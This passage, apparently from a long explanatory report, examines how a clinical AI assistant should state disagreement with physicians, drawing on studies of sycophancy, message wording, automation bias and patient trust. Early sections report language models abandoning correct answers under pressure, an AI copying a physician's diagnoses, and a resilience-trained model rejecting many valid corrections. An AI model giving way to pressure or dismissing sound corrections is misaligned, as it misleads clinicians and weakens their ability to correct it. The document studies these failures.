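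A hospital can also run the model many times and keep only the next steps that appear in more than half of the answers. Across the 21 configurations, this majority vote cut the share of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% and of severe ones from 41.0% to 9.7%. It kept 73.1% of the expert's helpful steps and filtered out 20.5%. These figures overstate the benefit, because the starting percentages count a step that appeared in even one of 20 answers, and a physician reading a single answer would usually not have seen it. Running a model 20 times also costs about 20 times as much. Voting removes occasional errors but not consistent ones, so GPT-4o would still have given physicians 29.6% of the potentially fatal steps. Voting also would not have helped GPT-4o in the arguments, where it gave the same wrong answer nearly every time.

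In GPT-5, longer reasoning raised resilience from 54.3% to 93.8% but lowered corrigibility from 86.4% to 26.3%. It also reduced the accuracy GPT-5 lost to the misleading notes, from 10.4 points to between 1.7 and 4.4. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning had no consistent effect on that loss. What a model reasons about may matter more than how long it reasons. In the traces that Ping and colleagues analysed, models that spent more than 40% of their sentences re-examining their own earlier answer, rather than the medical facts, gave way about 77% of the time. This is only a correlation, and a written trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but it suggests that an assistant facing an objection should recheck the patient's findings and not just ask itself whether it was wrong.

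Training can make a model keep its correct answers under pressure almost every time. Xiao and colleagues tested Llama 3.1, a small open model that at first kept only 1.6% of its correct answers under pressure. After they trained it on examples of a stronger model holding its position, it kept 99.8%. Training on examples of good medical reasoning without any pressure had raised the figure only to 6.4%, so the model had to see how to respond to a challenge. Instructing the model to put evidence above deference, without extra training, raised it to 8.0%. The model trained to hold its position also resisted misinformation better in a separate test of general knowledge, though far from perfectly.

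The drawback of resilience training appeared when Xiao and colleagues gave models valid clinical evidence that their answer was wrong. The model trained for resilience accepted the correction in 59.7% of cases. Models trained with two other methods, which aimed to teach both resisting and accepting persuasion, accepted it in 78.4% and 98.0% of cases but were much easier to talk out of correct answers. The resilient model had the best combined score, 90.0%, but its initial answers were right on about three-quarters of the questions, which favors a model that holds firm. On a ward where the physician's objections are usually sound, the same model would reject many good corrections. If Dr. Parker told it about the black stools, it might well keep recommending full-dose anticoagulation.

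## How and when the AI should state its disagreement

Suppose PE-TER has weighed Dr. Parker's objection properly and still favours anticoagulation. It now has to tell her in a message she will probably read between patients. She may dismiss a sound concern if the message is vague, or give up a sound plan if it sounds more certain than PE-TER is. Timing matters too, because whoever gives an opinion first can influence the other.

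### What the message should contain

The message should give the AI's claim, the evidence for it in this patient, how sure the AI is, what would change its assessment, and what it wants the physician to do. For Dr. Parker's patient, with invented figures, PE-TER could fill in these parts as follows:

- Claim: full-dose anticoagulation is better for this patient than monitoring.
- Evidence: the patient is breathless with a fast pulse, and the record has no leg ultrasound to rule out a larger clot.
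- Risk and confidence: the risk of another clot within three months is 5 in 100 with monitoring and 1 in 100 with treatment. The risk of a major bleed is 1 in 100 with monitoring and 4 in 100 with treatment. PE-TER is about 65% sure that treatment is the better choice.
- What would change the assessment: clear scans of both legs, signs of fresh bleeding, or a patient who minds a bleed much more than a clot.
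- Action: order the ultrasound today and review the decision when the result arrives.

The AI has to make a claim specific enough that it could be proved wrong. "Consider anticoagulation" is too vague, and Dr. Parker has already considered it. The AI also has to give evidence about her patient, since she already knows that embolism can kill. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026), physicians who evaluated language models' diagnostic reasoning found that it often lacked supporting evidence, and they trusted the models less as a result, even when the diagnosis looked correct.

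Risk and confidence are easy to confuse. PE-TER could be very sure that a risk is small, or quite unsure about a risk that would be grave if real. If it says only "high risk", Dr. Parker can't tell whether it is describing the risk or its own confidence. She can also see from the figures how close the decision is. Among 100 such patients, treatment would prevent four clots and cause three major bleeds, so a patient who minds a bleed twice as much as a clot should prefer monitoring.

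Telling a physician what would change the AI's assessment gives her a way to answer it. *CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built with this in mind for psychiatrists who review data on patients' sleep, movement and phone use between appointments. The system assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep separately before combining them, and keeps any disagreements visible. Twenty-two psychiatry clinicians compared it with a simpler version and rated it higher for giving them grounds to challenge the system and for separating what they could rely on from what they needed to check. It didn't clearly help them decide what to follow up first, and the ratings don't show that they made better decisions.

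CHORAL also distinguishes missing details that can be found in the record from those that need outside information. PE-TER should do the same, looking up last week's kidney results itself and asking Dr. Parker only for what it can't learn any other way, such as what the patient wants.

All of this has to fit in a few sentences. Koh and colleagues interviewed 12 psychiatrists, one of whom said, "There simply is not time to read through lengthy text." Others wanted the main concerns first and the details on request. PE-TER could put the trial data and its full reasoning behind a link, but it should state the two risks and its confidence in the message itself.

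### Three wordings for the embolism case

PE-TER could express its disagreement as a question, a stated concern or a firm warning. The first two messages below are based on the facts available when Dr. Parker enters her plan. The third applies if the next morning's ultrasound finds a clot in a thigh vein and nobody has changed the plan.

| Wording | Message |
|---|---|
| Question | "What is your main reason for monitoring? I lean towards full-dose anticoagulation and am about 65% sure. I put the risk of another clot at 5 in 100 with monitoring and 1 in 100 with treatment, and of a major bleed at 1 in 100 and 4 in 100. The record has no leg ultrasound. Could we get one today? Clear scans or fresh bleeding would move me towards your plan." |
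| Stated concern | "I disagree with monitoring and am about 65% sure that full-dose anticoagulation is better. Without a leg ultrasound, we could be leaving a larger clot untreated. I put the risk of another clot at 5 in 100 with monitoring and 1 in 100 with treatment, and of a major bleed at 1 in 100 and 4 in 100. Please order the ultrasound today. Clear scans or fresh bleeding would move me towards your plan." |
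| Firm warning | "Please start full-dose anticoagulation now unless the patient is bleeding. This morning's ultrasound shows a clot in the left thigh vein, and the plan is still to give no anticoagulant. I now put the risk of another clot at 30 in 100 with monitoring and 3 in 100 with treatment. The bleeding risks are still 1 in 100 and 4 in 100. I am about 95% sure that treatment is better." |

Dr. Parker would learn the same things about the patient from the question as from the stated concern. Under the two-challenge rule, the AI would ask the question first and then state the concern. The firm warning is stronger because the patient's situation is worse, and the figures in the warning have changed to match.

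The AI can soften a message by changing its tone, its force and the order of its parts, but it must still convey the same risk, the same confidence and the fact that it disagrees. If PE-TER wrote, "Monitoring is a reasonable choice here. You might consider a leg ultrasound at some point," both sentences would be defensible, but Dr. Parker would conclude that PE-TER agrees with her.

Developers could test for this by showing each version to clinicians who haven't seen the case and asking them for the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its estimate of the risks. If the answers differ between the polite and blunt versions, the softening has gone too far. Questions need particular care, because one like "Have you considered that this patient could die?" accuses Dr. Parker without giving PE-TER's estimate of how likely death is.

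### Recommendations, flags and lists of options

A direct recommendation is clear, but clinicians may follow it when it's wrong. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 laypeople. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a crisis hotline about men in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. The researchers randomly varied each man's race and religion. Some participants received advice from a language model that the researchers had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

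Without advice, clinicians showed no significant bias, but those who received the biased model's advice as direct recommendations did. Across all the calls that group judged, the odds of choosing the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for others. Among clinicians who saw the same model's output only as flags for "risk of violence", neither difference was significant. Laypeople showed the same pattern.

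But flags also weakened the effect of good advice. With an unbiased model, a recommendation to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. A hospital that uses flags to protect physicians from bad advice should expect physicians to ignore more of the good advice.

A later experiment on treatment decisions compared three formats and found that the most direct was the best. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 critical care physicians up to six difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure. Five specialists had already rated every option. The researchers chose complex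 cases of a kind that the AI tended to handle badly.

| What physicians saw | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |

Physicians did far better with the single recommendation than if they had simply followed it. They often treated it as a starting point. When the advice was poor, the share who chose a plan one step away from the AI's rose from 25.5% to 38.8%, though this could be due to chance. Those nearby plans were much more likely to be top-rated than plans further away. One physician spent longer on the case because "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision."

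Lists of options seem to have been harder to use. Some physicians were frustrated when the AI presented opposing suggestions with similar confidence, and 23 of the participants who were shown options to avoid wanted to know what to do instead.

The sepsis result doesn't show that direct advice is safe. Showing a single recommendation was significantly better only than showing options to avoid, and no format was significantly better than having no AI. Physicians also became more likely to choose exactly what the AI recommended, by about as much when the advice was bad as when it was good.

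The two experiments' results may differ because of the choices they offered. A participant who doubted the advice to call the police could only accept or reject it, whereas a physician treating sepsis could keep the recommended fluids and change the drugs. Dr. Parker also has intermediate options, such as getting the ultrasound before deciding, so a clear recommendation with its reasons seems suitable. For a yes-or-no decision, beginning with the evidence may be safer.

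Some developers adapt the AI's tone to the physician's seniority. In *Personalized explanations for clinician-AI interaction in breast imaging diagnosis*, Calisto, Abrantes and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that communicates differently with novices and experts. According to Simbo AI, a software vendor, the study had 52 clinicians. It reports that junior clinicians made 39.2% fewer errors with a more direct assistant, while senior ones made 5.5% fewer with a more suggestive one. A vendor has reason to present the results favourably, but it's plausible that novices benefit from more direct advice. They may also be the least able to resist it when it's wrong. An assistant that adapts its tone should still report the same risks and the same confidence to a resident and a consultant.

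### Reasons and stated confidence

Physicians often ignore good advice from AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists switched to the AI's correct advice in only about 10% of the cases where they should have (139 of 1,384). They were much better at resisting bad advice, keeping their own correct answer in 85.6% of the cases where the AI was wrong. When an AI disagrees with physicians like these, its message has to make good advice more persuasive without also making bad advice more persuasive.

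Giving reasons might do this, because a physician can check them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. A control group worked alone. The other groups saw output from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

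Step-by-step reasoning worked best, raising accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone and by 7.2 over the bare diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians notice the model's mistakes, but their figures on wrong advice give only limited support for this. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis in 30.4% of cases when they saw step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25.0% or 30.6% when they saw the bare diagnosis, depending on whether the short accompanying text was correct.

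GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75%), so better advice may explain part of the benefit. An advantage remained after statistical adjustment for this difference. It disappeared in an analysis of only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, though this excluded many of the cases where advice could have made a difference.

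The ranked list did worst when the advice was wrong, even though a list can look balanced. Radiologists adopted its mistaken first choice in 63.3% of cases when the explanation was correct and 80.0% when it was not. Together with the sepsis experiment, this is a reason for PE-TER to say which plan it prefers instead of only including that plan in a list.

Confidence is harder to get right because language models tend to sound certain. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, German trainees in general practice described models that gave confident answers and revealed their limits only when challenged. One trainee said that agreement from the AI could give "a false sense of security". PE-TER should state that its confidence is 65% without Dr. Parker having to challenge it.

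A percentage is better than "probably" only if it is calibrated. Otherwise, a figure like 65% could make a guess look precise. Before a hospital displays the AI's percentages, it should therefore check past ones against actual outcomes. Where it can't, as with many treatment decisions, PE-TER could give a range and explain why it is unsure. Dr. Parker would then at least know whether the uncertainty comes from the scan, the risk of bleeding or the patient's preferences.

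### Who should give their view first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI should give its assessment before or after the physician. The trial recruited 70 American physicians, 39 of them residents and nearly all in internal medicine. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with instructions for working with a clinician.

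In the AI-first group, 27 physicians gave the AI the case, read its diagnoses and suggested next steps, and then wrote their own answers. In the AI-second group, 43 physicians first answered using ordinary resources such as Google and medical reference sites, then pasted the case and their answers into the chat. The AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering the physician's answers.

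In both groups, the AI could then combine the two assessments in a table that listed each diagnosis, who had proposed it (the physician, the AI or both), and the evidence for and against it. Physicians could discuss the table with the AI before submitting a final answer. This is a good format for disagreement because it shows who thinks what and exposes both sides' ideas to criticism.

Two graders scored the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the next steps without knowing which group each answer came from. Scores averaged 85% with AI first, 82% with AI second and 75% with ordinary resources. The difference between AI first and AI second was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

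The 75% comes from the AI-second physicians' own answers before they saw the AI's. Some of their improvement to 82% could therefore come from taking another look at the case rather than from the AI.

Everett and colleagues give three figures for the AI working alone: 90% in the abstract, 87% in the results and a median of 89.5% in the discussion. The 87% appears to be the mean, and the 90% is probably the median rounded up. All three are based on 30 of the AI's answers. The AI alone scored higher than either group of physicians, but not significantly.

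The order had a clearer effect on the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions. AI-first physicians scored 8.9 points higher on these than AI-second physicians. Within the AI-second group, scores on these decisions rose in 52 of 146 cases after the physician saw the AI's view and fell in 12 (8%), mostly by one point out of four. The AI's advice may also have made some AI-first physicians' answers worse, but the trial couldn't measure this because those physicians had given no earlier answer to compare.

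Going second also made the AI less independent. The researchers sampled 29 cases from each group and checked whether the AI's list contained all three diagnoses that an AI-second physician had initially given for the same case. The list contained all three in 48% of cases when the AI had seen those diagnoses, and in 3% when it hadn't. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%. As in the experiments by Lopez and colleagues, instructing the AI to work independently didn't prevent this influence.

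When the AI copies a physician's diagnoses, the table shows them as points of agreement. Nearly all the physicians (97% in the AI-second group) reported that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own list of diagnoses. Some of that confidence may have come from seeing their own diagnoses repeated.

Having the AI give its assessment before it sees the physician's, as Lopez and colleagues recommend, would stop it from copying hers. The software could also hide the AI's assessment until she has written her own, so that she can't copy it either. The trial didn't test this arrangement, and it would take more of the physician's time than reading the AI's answer first. Physicians who saw the AI's answer first averaged 631 seconds per case, while those who were assigned to see it second and followed the instructions averaged 723.

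Having the AI give its opinion before the physician does may still be better when a decision is urgent, or when the AI is much more accurate than the physician. The AI in this trial was strong enough that physicians could improve their scores just by adopting its suggestions. Seeing a weaker AI's suggestions first could lower their scores. With either AI, physicians contribute fewer ideas of their own when it goes first.

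In the embolism case, PE-TER should record its assessment when the scan result arrives and show it after Dr. Parker enters a plan but before the plan takes effect. By then she has committed to a view but can still easily change it. If the patient is collapsing, PE-TER should show its assessment immediately. Whether it should use a pop-up is a separate question.

The first message also has to be complete, because many physicians won't ask for more. A third of the AI-second group never continued the conversation after submitting their answers, yet all of them changed something after reading the AI's analysis. The software, rather than the AI, should assemble the comparison of the two views, since the AI failed to display it in 10% of AI-second cases.

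One exchange in the trial shows why the message should include the evidence. The AI reported that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the case didn't mention one. The recorded temperature was 99.6 °F, below the usual threshold of 100.4 °F, and the AI conceded the point. If the AI had given only a diagnosis, the physician would not have seen the claim about a fever and could not have challenged it.

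### An AI that argues the other side

A devil's advocate argues against the prevailing view whether or not they believe the arguments. Organisations use the role to stop groups from agreeing too quickly, but Han and Martelaro (2026) explain in *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* that people argue less convincingly for points they don't believe, and that colleagues may come to dislike someone who always objects. An AI can play the role without this social consequence. Han and Martelaro cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which found that a language model could, under the right conditions, improve teams' decisions on risk predictions by challenging them.

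In Han and Martelaro's experiment, 45 design students redesigned a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, one group only reflected on their work, another followed written prompts about conflicts between the people the site would serve, and a third faced an AI that raised such conflicts in a deliberately adversarial tone. The prompt and AI groups both reported reconsidering more and made more improvements than the group that only reflected. The AI group also produced and discarded more ideas than the prompt group.

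This is weak evidence for medicine. A design task has no single right answer, and designers lose little by changing their work, whereas a physician who keeps reconsidering a treatment may delay it. Much of the benefit also came from written prompts, so a short checklist might work almost as well on a ward.

An assistant that always played devil's advocate would also make its real disagreements useless as evidence. If PE-TER argued against every plan, Dr. Parker couldn't tell whether it actually disagreed with hers. When she asks for counterarguments, the software should clearly distinguish them from its own assessment. "You asked for the best case against monitoring. This is not my overall recommendation" would be enough.

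With that label, the role could be most useful when physician and AI agree. Pozzi and colleagues warn that such agreement can confirm a shared mistake. If Dr. Parker had chosen anticoagulation from the start, PE-TER would have had no objection. She could still have asked for the best case against the treatment, and PE-TER would have brought up the earlier bleed and the kidney disease.

### When the patient hears the disagreement

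Patients may see the AI's view in their records or on a screen in the consulting room, or hear it from the physician. Their reaction matters because, according to *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, trust is a key determinant of whether patients follow the care their physicians recommend.

*When AI Disagrees* (Chen, Sun et al., 2026) tested how a dissenting AI affects that trust. In the study, 135 American adults took part in an online session about stress with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to play a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant called CareBot, which either agreed or disagreed.

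When CareBot disagreed, participants saw the medical question as more uncertain and therefore trusted the doctor less. Agreement made the recommendation more credible but also made the doctor seem lazier, perhaps because the doctor appeared to need a machine for a simple answer. Penn State's own account, *AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors*, attributes the impression of laziness to disagreement, but the study's abstract links it to agreement.

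An experiment on lung scans comes closer to Dr. Parker's blood clot case than a low-stakes talk with a simulated doctor does. Madanay (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that a scan had found a small nodule in their lung. Some heard only from a radiologist, while others also learned that an AI had agreed with the radiologist or had recommended less or more testing.

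Participants penalised the radiologist only for recommending less than the AI. Those who saw this kind of disagreement rated their agreement with the radiologist at 4.01 on average on a six-point scale, compared with 4.55 to 4.63 in the other groups. Only 47.9% of them chose the follow-up the radiologist recommended, compared with 63% when there was no AI. They were also less willing to recommend the radiologist to family and friends.

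Dr. Parker is in the same position, because she wants to do less than PE-TER. Her patient's fear of bleeding might make monitoring more welcome, but it may not fully protect her. In the lung experiment, when the radiologist recommended less than the AI, people who generally prefer less medical care didn't agree significantly more than people with neutral preferences.

Some of the loss of trust may come from the use of AI itself rather than from disagreement. In a survey experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust*, merely mentioning that a doctor used AI lowered respondents' trust. Madanay found no such drop when the AI agreed with the radiologist. Both studies asked people to react to a description, and patients who know their doctor may respond differently.

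Lower trust isn't always bad. If the AI is right, a patient's doubts may prompt a useful question. And when two treatments are both reasonable, a patient who thinks the matter is settled has been misled. The aim should be for patients to understand the uncertainty without concluding that their physician is incompetent.

In the Penn State account, Chen suggests that a doctor could mention that one of the tools has highlighted some points worth exploring together. That wording works for a minor query but would hide too much when the choice is whether to take an anticoagulant. Chen's co-author Sundar recommends explaining why the AI might disagree, for instance because its training data came mostly from white Western patients. This can help if the explanation is true of this AI and relevant to this patient, but otherwise the physician is inventing an excuse to ignore the AI.

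PE-TER should normally send its disagreement to Dr. Parker first, so she can check it and choose how to raise it. She might then tell the patient, "The software favours a blood thinner. I would rather watch you closely because of your earlier bleed. The drug lowers the chance of another clot but raises the chance of serious bleeding. Which worries you more?" If the patient asks PE-TER whether it agrees with Dr. Parker, it should answer truthfully, give the same risks it gave Dr. Parker, and suggest that the three of them discuss the choice.

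## When the AI is wrong and the physician gives way

An AI that keeps its assessment and argues for it well will change some physicians' minds, including some who were right. The same feature of a message can correct some people and mislead others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in photographs. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, which raised their accuracy by 8.6 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 14.6 when the AI was wrong. For others, who also saw a language model's explanation of the answer, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss was 21.1.

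On these figures, adding the explanation helps overall if the AI is right in more than about 58% of cases. It was right in 83%, so the explanations helped. But that calculation counts all errors alike, and most of the improvement with AI came from recognising harmless moles, where a mistake does the least harm. A developer who makes PE-TER more persuasive faces the same trade-off, where the possible harms are clots and bleeds.

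### Wrong advice from language models

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside the usual resources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

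Physicians given error-free AI advice scored an average of 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given advice containing planted errors. The difference was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

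These averages understate the harm one wrong recommendation can do, because half of the second group's cases came with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the drop on the other three was about twice as large. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. But *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises another experiment, a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which wrong AI advice reduced accuracy significantly below its unaided level.

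*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) studied errors that an AI made by itself. The researchers built CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook and answers with citations. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answers and the cited passages, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, though some of the improvement may have come from thinking again, since no group reconsidered its answers without CORA. The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. (In the Tool to Teammate trial, scores on key decisions fell in 8% of cases after physicians saw the AI's view.)

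Over-reliance may also occur outside written cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a sign of it with a voice-based AI that made suggestions while physicians questioned a simulated patient.

### Whether experience, training or explanations help

Radiologists faced this problem before language models arrived. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the AI seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

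Inexperienced readers gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced readers, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones. Experience helped, but even very experienced readers lost almost half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. The AI was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, which would make it a poor product today, but people come to trust a good assistant in the same way, after seeing it be right repeatedly.

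Wrong AI diagnoses barely affected the accuracy of the 153 primary care physicians whom Xu and colleagues tested. But the physicians had only a photograph to go on, and their first diagnosis was right in just 11.5% of cases without AI, so they had few correct answers to lose. The comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more useful. More of the students than the physicians were "deferential", meaning that they were right only on images where the AI was also right. But this measure partly reflects knowledge, because a sceptical student who couldn't recognise the disease would also count as deferential. Deferential participants also tended to have been less accurate before they saw any advice, so the people an AI could help most may be the easiest to mislead.

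Training hasn't been shown to solve the problem. The Pakistani physicians were still vulnerable to the AI's errors after 20 hours of training, and because the study had no untrained group, we can't tell how much the training helped.

Explanations sometimes fail to help physicians spot an AI's bad reasoning. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. According to Michigan Engineering, the explanations highlighted the areas of a chest X-ray that the AI had used most. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, whether an explanation was correct made little difference to whether radiologists followed the advice. They may not have been checking the explanations closely.

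Citations had the most striking effect. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether each cited passage supported CORA's answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians abandoned their answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one citation supported CORA, and in 2 of 25 if they thought none did. These numbers are small, and physicians rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so some may have found a passage supportive because the answer had already persuaded them.

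Trusting citations was still reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others. But a citation can mislead when the passage is about the right disease and doesn't establish the answer. PE-TER could truthfully cite the American guideline that calls anticoagulation the mainstay of therapy for embolism, but that doesn't establish what to do about a small, subsegmental clot in someone who has bled before. PE-TER should quote a passage about such patients or tell Dr. Parker that it found none.

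### When physicians reject good advice

Physicians also leave a great deal of correct advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran a trial in which some physicians could use a language model and others had only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the trial's 50 participants had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be chance. The model alone scored 16 points above the group without it. The physicians who had the model may have rejected good answers or asked questions that didn't produce them.

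Sometimes both failures appear in the same experiment. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* cites a randomised study of videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. Physicians disregarded correct AI guidance in 16% of cases, and changed 9% of their initially correct assessments to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. The dermatologists described earlier, who rarely accepted a correction they needed, were slightly more likely to change a right diagnosis to a wrong one because of the AI than to change a wrong one to a right one.

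Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that physicians don't know how to use information that conflicts with what they already believe, even when it would lead them to the right answer. They see this as a central obstacle to physicians and algorithms working well together, because an algorithm can outperform a physician only by sometimes contradicting her. The algorithm therefore has to give accurate advice and also change physicians' minds when they are wrong. Marwaha and colleagues suggest structured protocols for how physicians and algorithms exchange information.

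The first part of the argument is hard to dispute. In the earlier invented example of a more accurate AI whose errors were independent of the physician's, the AI was right in 27 of 34 disagreements. Any improvement has to come from those 27 cases, while any harm from wrong advice comes mostly from the other 7. At the bedside, nobody knows which group a case belongs to, so an assistant can't directly follow an instruction to change physicians' minds when they are wrong. It can only make its case easy to check, and then find out from results whether the checking works.

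### Going along without being persuaded

A physician can also follow advice she doesn't believe. *Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) calls this "algorithmic deference" and distinguishes it from automation bias. Suppose Dr. Parker reads PE-TER's message and still thinks monitoring is better. If she monitors the patient and another clot forms, people will ask why she ignored the warning. If she gives the drug and the patient bleeds, she at least followed the advice, and she might prescribe it for that reason alone.

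In Shared CAIRE, a British project, 21 doctors saw actors playing patients and decided, with advice from an AI, whether to start insulin or advise a caesarean. The University of York's *Doctor Says No* (2024) reports that there were 63 consultations and that the doctors learned only afterwards that the AI was simulated. In some scenarios, its advice contradicted clinical guidance. One doctor who received such advice said, "It made me second guess myself quite a lot." Another "did feel slightly under pressure" to start insulin, and would have been more comfortable continuing with lifestyle changes if the AI hadn't been there.

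In that second scenario, however, the AI's advice agreed with clinical guidance, so the pressure may have improved the decision. The interviews show that doctors feel this pressure but not how often they give in to it. Outside clinicians who reviewed transcripts rated only 10% of those consultations as below expectations. But Lawton and colleagues cite a survey of 929 doctors in which only 54% felt confident about ignoring AI recommendations they disagreed with.

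Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools give clinicians information without recommendations until product liability law changes. Doctors in the study generally preferred that arrangement, but it may not remove the pressure to agree with the AI. One doctor who felt "a bit guilty" about disagreeing was using the version that gave no recommendation, according to the label on the quotation. And in the sepsis experiment, physicians did best with a single clear recommendation.

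A better remedy would be for PE-TER to say when it considers the physician's plan defensible. It could write, "I disagree and favour anticoagulation, but monitoring with a leg ultrasound is within accepted practice." The disagreement has to come first, or she may think PE-TER agrees with her. Such a sentence may or may not help her in court, but it would at least make clear that PE-TER isn't accusing her of a mistake.

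A physician's deference also misleads the assistant. If Dr. Parker orders the drug only to protect herself, PE-TER may count her order as a second opinion in its favour. It should ask whether she now agrees before recording that she does.

### Wrong colleagues

Bad advice from a trusted colleague can do the same harm as bad advice from an AI, so an AI's errors may need no special concern. In the simulation with fatal drug doses, which involved no AI, staff let most of an attending physician's dangerous decisions pass unchallenged. The Pakistani trial compared wrong AI advice with correct AI advice, so its 14-point difference might be the effect of wrong advice from any respected source. Testing this would require giving physicians the same wrong advice, labeled as an AI's for some and a colleague's for others, which the trial didn't do.

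Even if one wrong message does equal harm whether it comes from a colleague or a model, a mistaken model can give the same advice in every hospital that uses it, while a mistaken colleague misleads only the few physicians who ask. If Dr. Parker consults a second physician, that physician may have read the same advice from the model. She also knows which of her colleagues are overcautious about clots, whereas PE-TER may sound equally fluent on subjects it handles well and subjects it handles badly.

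Better models will make fewer errors, but the remaining ones won't necessarily be easier to catch. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that people tend to monitor automated systems poorly, especially very reliable ones. A physician who has seen 200 good recommendations from PE-TER may not read the next one closely.

An AI has an advantage over a colleague because a hospital can test it on hundreds of cases, find out where physicians wrongly follow it, and change its messages for everyone at once. Colleagues sometimes mislead physicians too, so it isn't reasonable to demand an assistant that never does, but a hospital should still measure how often its assistant misleads them.

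### Measuring whether it persuades the right people

A useful assistant should change physicians' minds much more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues measured how often physicians who were initially wrong switched to the AI's correct answer, and how often physicians who were initially right kept their answer when the AI was wrong. Subtracting the second rate from 100% gives the share of initially right physicians who gave way.

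The table shows these rates for CORA and for the dermatologists mentioned earlier. The last three columns apply them to 100 disagreements in which exactly one side is right, and give the net change in correct answers.

| Advice | Switched when the AI was right | Gave way when the AI was wrong | Net change, AI right in 80 of 100 | Net change, AI right in 50 of 100 | Net change, AI right in 20 of 100 |
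|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, all answers | 64.3% | 35.4% | +44 | +14 | −15 |
| CORA, physician saw support in a citation | 76.9% | 65.2% | +48 | +6 | −37 |
| CORA, physician saw no support | 34.0% | 8.0% | +26 | +13 | 0 |
| Dermatologists' AI | 10.0% | 14.4% | +5 | −2 | −10 |

Citations that looked supportive made physicians more likely to switch to CORA's answer, but their switching depended less on whether CORA was right. Physicians who saw apparent support were only 1.2 times as likely to switch when CORA was right as when it was wrong, compared with about four times for those who saw none. The extra persuasion is still worth having if the AI is right in 80 of 100 disagreements, but it does serious harm if the AI is right in only 20. CORA was right in 78% of the disagreements that these rates cover.

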